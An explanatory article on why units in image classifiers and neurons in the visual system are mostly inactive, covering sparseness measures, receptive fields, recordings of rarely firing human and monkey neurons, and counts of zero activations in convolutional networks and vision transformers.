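# Why units in vision networks are mostly inactive, and how to find the images they respond to

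## What a unit computes and how its sparsity is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next, using small computing elements called units. Training adjusts the units' settings until the final scores are right on a large set of labelled photographs, but nobody decides in advance what any one unit should detect. To find out, researchers show the network pictures and record the unit's output, which in many networks is usually zero. For example, a unit that detects curves of one orientation gives little or no output for a picture region without such a curve, and most regions have none. Finding what a unit detects therefore means searching for rare events.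 How rare they are depends on the unit and on what one counts.

### From pixels to maps of activations

A colour picture enters the network as a grid with three numbers per pixel. A convolutional layer moves a small window over this grid. At each position, it multiplies every number in the window by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds another learned number, the bias. The sum is the pre-activation. A 3×3 window on a colour picture needs 27 weights and one bias, and the layer uses the same 28 numbers at every position, so it tests for the same pattern everywhere. The results, arranged by window position, form a map called a channel. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, each with its own weights. The next layer takes all these maps as its input, in place of the three colours.

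*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, a classifier that later work usually calls InceptionV1. Its layer 3b has an output of 28×28×480, or 480 channels with 784 positions each.

A unit is one element of the network that outputs a single number. This definition is clear in a fully connected layer, where every element takes in the whole previous layer, but in a convolutional layer a unit can be either a whole channel or one position in a channel. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, treat every position of every channel as a separate unit, which gives the first layer of the classifier AlexNet 55×55×96 = 290,400 units. That is natural for a comparison with the brain, where each neuron has its own patch of the visual field. But all positions of a channel share their weights, so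 someone who wants to know what the layer detects has only 96 channels to explain. Searches for preferred images usually treat the channel as the unit and read it either at one position or after pooling the positions into one number.

Before a map goes on to the next layer, each pre-activation z passes through an activation function, and the result is the activation. The most common choice in the older classifiers is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

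a = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves a pre-activation of 3.2 unchanged but turns both −0.2 and −200 into exactly 0, which adds nothing to any sum in the next layer. The zero also doesn't show how close the unit came to firing, so *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) plots pre-activations for ReLU networks.

Each position on a map depends on only part of the picture, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that part for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer l has a window of width k_l and moves it s_l steps at a time (the stride), the width in pixels is

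r₀ = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1)

Two layers with windows of width 3 and strides of 1 give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide.

Those pixels don't all matter equally. In the 5-pixel example, the middle pixel can influence the output along three routes, the pixels beside it along two, and the outermost along one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. It shows that in many idealized networks this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The effective field, the area where pixels have a non-negligible influence, widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to the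 number of layers. In a deep network, the effective field may therefore be a modest fraction of the theoretical one. The proof relies on simplifications, such as random weights, but the paper's simulations with ReLU produced nearly the same shape. An object at the edge of a receptive-field crop therefore probably had little effect on the response.

A probe image is an image that a researcher shows to a network to record a unit's activation, and a probe set is the collection of such images. A preferred stimulus is an input that drives a unit close to its strongest possible response within a stated set of inputs. The preferred stimulus depends on that set. For example, Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area that object recognition depends on, using a reference set of eight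 white silhouettes: a camel, a cat, a face, a lamp, a bird, a jeep, a tree and a jug. A neuron that responds most to the jug among these eight may still respond far more strongly to an image outside the set.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the activation frequency p, the fraction of inputs (or of positions) on which a unit's activation exceeds zero or some other stated threshold. People who want to shrink networks tend to use its complement. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, define the average percentage of zeros, or APoZ, of a channel over N images and a map of M positions:

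APoZ = (number of exact zeros among the N × M activations) / (N × M)

With ReLU and a threshold of zero, APoZ is 1 − p, counted over positions. In a fully connected layer M is 1, so the same formula counts images. Hu and colleagues compute APoZ for convolutional and fully connected layers in the same network, so comparing the two kinds of layer means comparing a fraction of positions with a fraction of images.

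Neither number takes any notice of how strong the responses are. Lifetime sparseness does. For a unit with responses r₁ to r_n to n stimuli, Zhivago and Arun use the form

S = [1 − (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

The fraction in the middle is the square of the average response divided by the average of the squared responses. If all responses are equal, the fraction is 1 and S is 0. The fraction shrinks as a few strong responses make up more of the total.

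If a unit responds with 5 to one of ten images and with 0 to the rest, its average response is 0.5, the square of that average is 0.25, and its average squared response is 25/10 = 2.5. The fraction is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so S = 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the unit responds with 5 to two of the images instead, the average is 1, the average squared response is 5, the fraction is 0.2, and S = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. Dividing by 1 − 1/n only scales S so that its maximum is 1. Zhuang and colleagues omit this division, which would limit S to 0.9 for ten images but makes little difference for the 2,000 they used.

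When all non-zero responses are equal, S is (1 − p)/(1 − 1/n), which just restates the activation frequency. This no longer holds when the responses vary in strength. For example, a unit that is active on every image, with exponentially distributed strengths, has p = 1 but an S of about 0.5. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies the formula to artificial units and describes lifetime sparseness as the proportion of stimuli for which a unit is active. This description is loose because S rises as that proportion falls and also depends on the spread of strengths.

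Two further measures, skewness and kurtosis, describe the shape of the response distribution. Skewness is the average of (r − r̄)³ divided by the standard deviation cubed, where r̄ is the average response. It is positive when the long tail is on the high side. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* gives the version of kurtosis common in neuroscience, which is the average of (r − r̄)⁴ divided by the variance squared, minus 3. Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a kurtosis of 0, and *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* accordingly treats sparseness as having heavier tails than a bell curve.

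The measures can disagree badly even on toy data. Here every non-zero response has the same strength:

| Responds to | p | S | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 images | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 5.11 |
| 2 of 10 images | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 of 10 images | 0.90 | 0.11 | −2.67 | 5.11 |
| 1 of 100 images | 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.85 | 95.0 |

Kurtosis does not distinguish a unit that is nearly always off from one that is nearly always on, because both have rare responses far from their average. Skewness does, since it is positive for the first and negative for the second. S has the same maximum value whether a unit responds to only one image in a set of ten or only one in a set of a hundred, so a high S from a small probe set is weak evidence that the unit is that selective.

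A constant background also affects S. Adding 1 to every response of the unit in the top row lowers S from 1 to 0.56 but leaves skewness and kurtosis unchanged. Real neurons have such a background in their spontaneous firing, and Zhivago and Arun repeated their analysis after subtracting it.

Population sparseness uses the same formula for S, but r_i is the response of the i-th unit to a single stimulus and n is the number of units. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) give this definition in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*. In their recordings from 46 units in the auditory cortex of mice, the median lifetime sparseness for natural calls was 0.43 and the median population sparseness was 0.63.

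Lifetime and population sparseness can differ. Suppose ten units all respond equally to the same one image out of ten and to nothing else. Each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that image is 0 because all the units respond equally. For the other nine images, population sparseness is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, as it also does when computing lifetime sparseness for a unit that never responds. Population sparseness also depends on the scale of each unit's outputs. If one unit's outputs are a hundred times larger than the others', it dominates the sums and the population looks sparse however the others respond. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* corrects for this by dividing each neuron's responses by its own average before computing population sparseness. This division doesn't change a neuron's lifetime sparseness.

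### Counting positions and counting images

Whether a convolutional channel is "inactive on most inputs" depends on whether an input means a whole image or a single spatial position. Cammarata and colleagues report that a curve-detecting unit in layer 3b of InceptionV1 fires in 11% of cases, and that curve detectors in general fire at about 10% of spatial positions. If the 11% is a rate per position, the unit is active at about 86 of the 784 positions in its map per image, on average.

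If the 784 positions were independent, the chance that all of them are zero in an image would be 0.89⁷⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The channel would therefore be active somewhere in practically every image, even though it is zero at 89% of positions.

Positions aren't independent, so the multiplication only illustrates the point. The centres of neighbouring receptive fields are one effective stride apart, which is the product of the strides up to that layer. For 3b, with the network's 224-pixel input, this is 224/28 = 8 pixels. Two fields 80 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart share nine tenths of their width. Because of this overlap, and because photographs are full of long edges and large even surfaces, activity comes in clumps. If the 784 positions were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the channel would be active somewhere in about 90% of images; with 10, in 69%. If all positions switched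 on and off together, the share would be 11%, the lowest possible. Finding where a given channel lies between 11% and 100% requires counting on real images.

Measured sparsity also depends on the pooling method. Max pooling keeps the largest activation on the map, and mean pooling keeps the average. With ReLU, the two count the same images as active at a threshold of zero, because a single positive activation makes both the maximum and the mean positive. At any higher threshold, they can disagree. Suppose one image has an activation of 78.4 at a single position and zero everywhere else, and another has an activation of 1 at all 784 positions. The maxima are 78.4 and 1, and the means are 0.1 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, max pooling counts both images as active, and mean pooling counts only the second. Max pooling also ranks the first image higher, while mean pooling ranks the second higher,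 so the choice of pooling affects which images are identified as the unit's strongest.

Cropping each probe image to the size of the receptive field also avoids the ambiguity, because each crop then yields one number. The activation frequency over randomly placed crops is similar to the rate per position, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate per whole image.

### Activation functions without exact zeros

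Everything so far has leaned on ReLU's clean zero. Other activation functions do not supply one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where x is the pre-activation and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Its best-known uses, according to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), are in transformer networks. For large positive x, Φ(x) is nearly 1 and the function passes x through almost unchanged. For negative x it shrinks the value without removing it: −1 becomes −0.159, −2 becomes −0.046 and −3 becomes −0.004. The output is exactly zero only when x is zero (or so far below it that the computer rounds the result away). A count of exact zeros would thus put the APoZ of nearly any GELU unit close to 0%, however selective the unit is.

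The choice of threshold can determine whether a unit counts as mostly inactive. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the inputs to a neuron tend to follow a normal distribution. If a GELU unit's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, its output exceeds 0 50% of the time, the same as for ReLU, because GELU keeps the sign of its input. With a threshold of 0.1, the unit is active 43% of the time, and with a threshold of 1, 13%. But an output of −0.159 affects the next layer as much as +0.159 does, so one could instead count any output whose absolute value exceeds 0.1. By that measure, the same unit is active 77% of the time.

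The sparseness formula can also give invalid values here, because it assumes that responses are zero or positive. If a unit's response is 0.9 to one image and −0.1 to each of nine others, its mean response is 0 and S is 1.11, above the intended maximum of 1. Kurtosis and skewness still work on such data. A threshold at each unit's own top 1% of activations also works with any activation function, but it makes every unit active at about 1% of positions. It can therefore show where in an image a unit is strongly active, but not which units are sparse.

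## Preferred stimuli and rarely firing neurons in the brain, from 1959

Neuroscientists faced this search problem decades before image classifiers existed. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an experimenter can count them with a fine electrode placed beside the neuron while showing the animal one stimulus after another. Many neurons hardly fire until the animal is shown the right stimulus.

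*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, describes recordings from the nerve fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. One class of fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, but fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the object and the photograph moved together, the response disappeared.

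In the same year, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. These neurons responded little when the whole visual field was lit, but fired when a bar or edge appeared at the right place and angle. Hubel later recalled that they had been trying spots, and found their first such cell when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving line on the screen, a stimulus they hadn't planned to show.

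The usual model of a V1 cell of this kind is a weighted sum of the image followed by a threshold, which also describes a ReLU unit. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) treat it as the standard example of a feature detector, in which one pattern raises the sum above the threshold and all others leave the output at zero.

### Why few active cells might be useful

By 1972 Horace Barlow had generalized from such observations. He argued that only a small proportion of neurons at the higher levels of a sensory system are active at any moment, and that each active neuron carries a lot of information. He thought the aim was to represent the input completely with as few active neurons as possible.

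A group of 100 neurons can distinguish 100 things if exactly one is active at a time, but about 75 million if exactly five are. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* links Barlow's "cardinal" cells to older and more extreme proposals, including Jerzy Konorski's "gnostic" cells and Lettvin's "grandmother" cell, a neuron that would respond to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Spikes use a lot of energy, which is a separate argument for sparseness. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) cites calculations that put the most energy-efficient level of activity at around a few percent.

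In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field made Barlow's aim into an optimization problem, now known as sparse coding. Their model describes a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns. If I(x) is the brightness of pixel x, φ_i(x) is pattern i, and a_i is the amount of that pattern in the patch, the model minimizes

E = Σ_x [I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x)]² + λ Σ_i g(a_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The function g can be, for example, |a| or log(1 + a²). Both penalize many small amounts more than one large amount. With |a|, one pattern in the amount 1 has a penalty of 1, while four patterns in the amount 0.5 have a total penalty of 2, although the squares add up to 1 in both cases.

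Training alternates between finding the best amounts for each patch, with the patterns fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It must also control the size of the patterns. Otherwise they could grow while the amounts shrank, making the penalty ineffective.

One simple case shows where the zeros come from. Suppose g(a) = |a|, every pattern has length 1, and the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of any two add up to zero. Let b_i be the match between pattern i and the patch, which is the same kind of weighted sum that a unit computes. For a positive match, minimizing E gives

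a_i = max(0, b_i − λ/2)

This is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a match of 1 becomes 0.8, and a match of 0.15 becomes exactly 0. Olshausen and Field's learned patterns overlap, so their amounts depend on one another and the formula doesn't hold exactly, but the penalty still pushes the amounts for weak matches towards zero.

When trained on patches of natural scenes, the model developed small, oriented, edge-like patterns at a range of scales, although its objective has no term for edges. Waydo (2008), in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, calls the resemblance to receptive fields in V1 striking. He also applied sparse coding at a higher level, to image features that tolerate changes in an object's appearance. After exposure to unlabelled images from several categories, individual units in his model responded selectively to one category. These results show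 that a sparsity penalty can produce feature detectors, but not that real neurons minimize anything like E. The match with V1 concerns the shape of the patterns rather than how often the cells fire, and the amounts a_i, unlike firing rates, can be negative.

### A hundred pictures in half an hour

The best-known rarely firing neurons were recorded in people with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and researchers can add microwires that record single neurons. Many of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

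Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe the standard screening session. The patient sees about 100 pictures on a laptop, each shown six times for one second, in shuffled order, and presses a key to report whether the picture shows a person. This takes about half an hour. Because each wire picks up several neurons, the researchers then sort the spikes by shape. One wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only 1% of them came from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal. The researchers could see its response only after separating its spikes from the rest.

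The most famous of these neurons responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, places and animals. Waydo reports an average of 4.85 spikes in a fifth of a second after her picture appeared, compared with a background rate of 0.03 spikes per second. Rey and colleagues report that neurons in this region respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures in a session.

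Some of these neurons responded to two related people or objects, such as Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Preferences can also change during an experiment. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, showed patients composite pictures of a person in front of a landmark. Before patients saw the composites, 51 of 613 recorded units (single neurons or small groups that sorting could not separate) had responded to at least one picture. After patients learned the pairings, 21 of the 51 also began to respond to the other half of their pair. For example, a neuron that first fired for a relative of the patient began to fire for the Eiffel Tower as well.

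The 1–3% figure depends heavily on which neurons researchers count. A neuron that responds to one picture in a thousand has about a 90% chance of staying silent through a session of a hundred pictures. It would then look the same as a neuron that responds to nothing, so nobody would list it as selective. Any neuron that does respond during the session must respond to at least 1% of the pictures.

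The choice of pictures biases the estimate further. Researchers pick things the patient knows because they want responses to study. Rey and colleagues summarize earlier findings that pictures of relatives, the patients themselves and the experimenters are the most likely to produce a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. The response rate for such a set is probably higher than for pictures in general.

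### Estimating the response fraction from few pictures

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to infer the true response fraction, a, despite the short sessions. For a single neuron they treat every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. If the neuron then responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

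f(a | s) = (S + 1) · (S choose s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

The mean of this density is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures, that is 1/102, or about 1%. The estimate isn't zero because 100 pictures can't rule out a value in that range.

Pooling neurons improves the estimate. Ten silent neurons analysed separately each give an estimate of about 1%. If all ten share the same a, the data amount to 1,000 misses, and the estimate falls to about 0.1%. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed each session as a whole, using the number of neurons that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that produced at least one response. This assumes that all neurons have the same a.

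They applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The mean estimate of a was 0.54% when a response required at least two spikes and a rate five standard deviations above background, and 1.2% when the threshold was three standard deviations. They concluded that the most likely range was 0.2–1%.

Even at 0.54%, these neurons are much less selective than grandmother cells, which would each respond to only one person or object. Assuming the region has a billion neurons, about 5 million would respond to a typical picture. If a person recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them.

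Waydo and colleagues regard their figures as upper bounds, partly because the pictures were familiar and partly because many neurons near an electrode never produce a detectable spike. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify one to five. The figures could also be too low, since some of the silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognizing objects. Leaving out half of the silent neurons raised the estimates to 0.9% and 1.8%.

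If each unit responds to 0.54% of pictures, the model predicts that in a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, 15.9 units will respond, to 17.9 different pictures. When Waydo and colleagues checked this prediction, the actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. They considered this good agreement, given how much the sessions varied in size. But about half as many units responded as predicted, to nearly as many pictures, as one would expect if a minority of neurons produced most of the responses.

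Magyar and Collins tested that possibility on later recordings by Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*. Their model divides the neurons into two groups, with response fractions a₁ and a₂. If a share f of the neurons belongs to group 1, the probability that a randomly chosen neuron responds to k of S pictures is

P(k) = f · B(k; a₁) + (1 − f) · B(k; a₂), where B(k; a) = (S choose k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(S − k)

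The hippocampus data cover 1,194 units and an average of 97 pictures. The best single fraction is 0.26%. The best two-group fit has 6% of units responding to 2.6% of pictures and 94% responding to only 0.1%. These values give the following expected counts:

| Number of pictures with a response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 1,019 | 113 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Expected with one shared fraction | 928 | 235 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
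| Expected with two groups | 1,024 | 113 | 23 | 16 | 18 |

The single fraction fits poorly because it predicts too few silent units and almost none that respond to three or more pictures. Magyar and Collins also tried making the second group completely silent, but that left too few units with exactly one response. The large group apparently does respond, but very rarely.

In the same counts, the average response rate depends heavily on whether units that never responded are included. The 175 units that responded to at least one picture responded to 1.8% of the pictures on average, which is within the usual 1–3%. The average over all 1,194 units is 0.26%.

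Neurons probably don't fall into two sharply separate groups. Magyar and Collins present the model as an approximation, and the data can't distinguish groups whose response fractions are close together. The model fits data from the entorhinal cortex well but fits data from the parahippocampal cortex poorly. The evidence seems solid that response fractions differ enormously between neurons and that the neurons people write about are an unusual sample.

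Measured sparseness also depends on how it is defined. Studies of monkeys often use the ratio inside the formula for lifetime sparseness, and get values of 30–40%. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for one picture and at 1 spike per second for 99 others. It responds to 1% of the pictures by a threshold count, but its ratio is 60%. Magyar and Collins warn that the ratio can mostly reflect variation among weak responses.

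A rarely firing neuron also doesn't have to represent only one thing. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the activity of the whole population could recognize the category of pictures it had not been trained on. Some of the information is evidently in the pattern of activity across neurons, so finding the picture each neuron responds to most strongly would miss it.

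### Neurons that also have a least preferred image

Counting responses above a threshold suits neurons that are nearly silent in the background. A neuron with a background rate of 0.03 spikes per second can hardly fire less. Many neurons in the visual cortex have background rates high enough to fall as well as rise, so describing them as quiet feature detectors is incomplete.

One team recorded from neurons in V1 and V4 of macaque monkeys. V4 is a later visual area with neurons that respond to textures, curves and combinations of colours. The monkeys viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different photographs per session. The team then trained neural networks to predict each neuron's response to an image, and the predictions were accurate enough to use for 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons. The team ran 1.2 million photographs from the large labelled collection ImageNet through these models, too many to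 show a live animal.

The predicted responses ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all. The team measured sparseness by skewness, which a constant background rate doesn't affect. With a cut-off of 2, which the team admits is arbitrary, 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons counted as non-sparse. These counts come from the models' predictions, not from recordings. Skewness in the recordings, from 75 test images, correlated with the predicted values at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. This is reasonable support for the predictions, but 75 images are too few to show much about a long tail.

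The less sparse neurons tended to fire more while the monkey looked at a blank grey screen, and particular images reduced their firing below that level. Their least activating images resembled one another about as closely as their most activating images did. For non-sparse V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least activating images explained 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 13% for sparse neurons. Using two features per neuron is thus better than using one, but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

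Gondur and colleagues tested the idea more directly in V4. They ran 500,000 natural images through models of individual neurons, picked the ten highest and ten lowest for each, and showed these to the monkey in a later session. The typical "preferred" image produced a response higher than 98.5% of randomly chosen images did. The typical "anti-preferred" image came in at 5.5%. The anti-preferred images also reduced firing below its level during the blank grey screen that followed, so these neurons weren't merely failing to find anything they responded to. (The methods for searching during a recording, without a fixed model, come later.)

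Units in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with ReLUs, become much more one-sided with depth, while real neurons show no such trend. The units' median skewness rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one. Gondur and colleagues found a median of 0.87 in their 219 V4 neurons. In public recordings it was 1.17 for V1 and 0.69 for the inferior temporal cortex, which comes after V4.

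Another experiment tested whether people could use the anti-preferred images to predict responses. Participants first saw preferred images, anti-preferred images, both or neither. They then chose which of two images would produce the larger response, with feedback after every trial. The test covered ten V4 neurons and ten ResNet50 units. For V4, the responses came from the models because real responses were too noisy for people to predict.

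Average accuracy on the V4 models was 80.5%. People did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred images. Seeing only one kind was about as good as seeing none, perhaps because they learned much the same thing from the feedback. For the ResNet50 units, preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds together, and anti-preferred images alone made performance worse.

The images at the bottom of a ReLU unit's ranking can still be useful. When Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to predict the responses of ResNet50 units, adding anti-preferred images to the training set helped substantially, even for units that were active on only 5% of images. In their example of a unit that detects dogs, a network trained only on the unit's preferred images may learn to distinguish breeds and sizes of dog without learning what separates a dog from a cat or an aeroplane.

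## Why units in image classifiers are off for most inputs, 2011 to 2026

A ReLU unit with random starting weights outputs zero for about half of its inputs, because its pre-activation is as likely to be negative as positive. Training usually raises the share of zeros, in some layers to more than 90%. Researchers have counted these zeros since 2011, mostly to make networks faster or smaller, and have proposed several explanations for them. The explanation matters when looking for images that activate a unit, because a longer search will help if the unit's feature is rare but not if the unit can't fire at all.

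### Zeros in convolutional networks, 2011 to 2017

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, recommended ReLU for deep networks partly because it outputs exact zeros. They expected a representation with few active units to be easier to classify and to change less when the image changed slightly. Most of their networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training, an average of 83% of activations were zero on handwritten digits, and 68–74% on three other sets of small images.

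Some of those zeros were intentional, because the training objective included a penalty on the size of the activations, like the |a| penalty in sparse coding. To see how sparse a network could be without losing accuracy, Glorot and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the digits with penalties of different strengths, starting from none. Accuracy held up until about 85% of activations were zero.

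VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, had no such penalty. Hu and colleagues ran it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and computed the average percentage of zeros (APoZ) for every unit outside the output layer. These are the means for each layer, in order of depth:

| Group of layers | Mean APoZ of each layer |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 47%, 31% |
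| Convolutional 2 | 34%, 52% |
| Convolutional 3 | 48%, 49%, 70% |
| Convolutional 4 | 65%, 71%, 87% |
| Convolutional 5 | 77%, 80%, 93% |
| Fully connected | 75%, 74% |

The percentage of zeros generally rises with depth, although several early layers have fewer than a random network would. In the last convolutional layer, the average channel is active at 7% of positions, or about 13 of the 196 on its map. The fully connected layers appear less sparse, but their percentages are measured over images rather than positions. In total, 631 units, or about 5% of those in these layers, had an APoZ above 90%.

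Hardware engineers were interested in the same zeros because a chip can skip any multiplication by zero. *Energy-Efficient ConvNets Through Approximate Computing* (Moons, De Brabandere and colleagues, 2016) reports 50–90% zeros for three classifiers, depending on how many bits the chip uses for each number. In LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, the figure was 45% with 16 bits and 65% with 5 bits. Five bits can represent only 32 values, so small positive activations round to zero. Probably about a fifth of LeNet-5's outputs were positive but tiny.

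Shi and Chu (2017), in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units*, tracked unit outputs during 40 passes through the training data and found that 50–95% were zero, depending on the network and layer. In GoogLeNet, about 90% of values across the 480 channels of layer 3b were zero, measured after a pooling step. This fits well with the curve detectors in the same layer, which fire at about 10% of positions.

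A layer's average can hide large differences between its units. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Tripp showed the networks approximately the same 806 pictures the monkeys had seen and analysed the 674 units with the highest peak responses in each layer. Both population and lifetime sparseness were measured by excess kurtosis.

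Population sparseness was similar in the networks and the cortex. In the cortex it was higher than lifetime sparseness, but in every network layer it was lower. Tripp found that some units that were very rarely active accounted for a disproportionate part of the networks' sparseness, and that the remaining units were less sparse than average.

A few units that rarely respond can greatly raise the average kurtosis. A unit that responds equally to a tenth of the 806 pictures and not to the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 5, while a unit that responds to only one picture has 801. If seven of the 674 units responded to only one picture and the rest responded to a tenth of them, the average would be about 13. Choosing units by peak response also leaves out any unit that none of the pictures activated, so rarely active units may be more common than Tripp's sample suggests.

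### Vision transformers and networks without ReLU

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between exchanging information among patches and passing each patch through the same small two-layer network. The units discussed here are the hidden elements of that network, and each patch corresponds to a position on a convolutional map.

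In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023), Li, You and colleagues counted active units in ViT-B/16, a mid-sized model with 3,072 units in each of its 12 layers. The original ViT uses GELU, so they replaced it with ReLU to get exact zeros. This barely changed accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, which was 47.58% with ReLU and 47.78% with GELU. About half the activations were above zero at the start of training. By the end, only 6.3% were, or roughly 194 of the 3,072 units for a typical patch. The first few and last few layers had a larger share of active units than the layers in between.

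Larger models tended to be sparser. Li and colleagues showed this most carefully with T5, a language model, by changing only its depth or only its width. Wider versions of T5 had more active units per input, but a smaller share of their units was active. In ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, doubling and quadrupling the number of channels lowered the percentage of active units in almost every layer. The ResNets were less sparse than the ViTs, and every ResNet layer had more than 10% of its activations above zero.

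*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) extends the vision measurements to other image collections and to a different architecture, the Swin Transformer. It found that architecture, model size and training data all strongly affected sparsity, and that deeper networks tended to be sparser. Modifying the activation function improved sparsity by about 50% in the best cases, with only a minor loss of accuracy on images.

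For networks without ReLU, one can count negative pre-activations instead of zeros. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues did this in *Bug or Feature²* (2026) for a plain fully connected network, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a small language model, testing each with six activation functions, including GELU and SiLU, another smooth function. Typically 60–80% of pre-activations were negative. The exception was the ResNet with batch normalization, which subtracts each channel's average before the activation function.

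GELU's output can't fall below about −0.17 but has no upper limit, so a GELU unit with mostly negative pre-activations has an output near zero for most inputs and occasionally a large one. Larger modern language models show the same pattern. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as effectively sparse even though their activations are never strictly zero. Shvetsov and colleagues tested vision models that are small by current standards, so their 60–80% figure is at best a rough guide to the largest vision models.

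### Rare features, and networks trained on noise

The simplest explanation is that a unit detects something most pictures lack. Moons and colleagues say they counted so many zeros because many layers produce positive outputs only when certain features are present. The explanation also fits the rise in sparsity with depth, if later layers detect more specific things.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *On the Selective and Invariant Representation of DCNN*, offer some support from satellite and aerial photographs. They trained AlexNet on 35 categories and found that the sets of active channels were similar within a category and different between categories, most clearly in the later layers. They used an average response rather than zero as the threshold for counting a channel as active, so the result shows selectivity but can't be used to work out how often a channel's response is above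 zero.

Li and colleagues trained ViT on three kinds of altered data to test whether the rarity of features alone explains why units are mostly inactive. If it did, a network trained on pictures without recurring features should have dense activations.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on ImageNet-21k images after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. With 50% or 70% random labels, the network was sparser than with the original labels. With 100%, the early layers were sparser and the later ones denser, but in every layer fewer than 10% of units were active.

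Next they replaced the images with random pixels. Again the early layers became sparser, the last few became denser, and every layer stayed below 10%.

A network can memorize random data if it sees the same examples often enough, and memorization might produce sparse activations. In the last test, Li and colleagues therefore generated new random images with new random labels throughout training, so that the network never saw the same pair twice. The share of active units rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, while the first four layers were sparser than in the ordinary network. No layer came near 50%, the share active in a random network before training.

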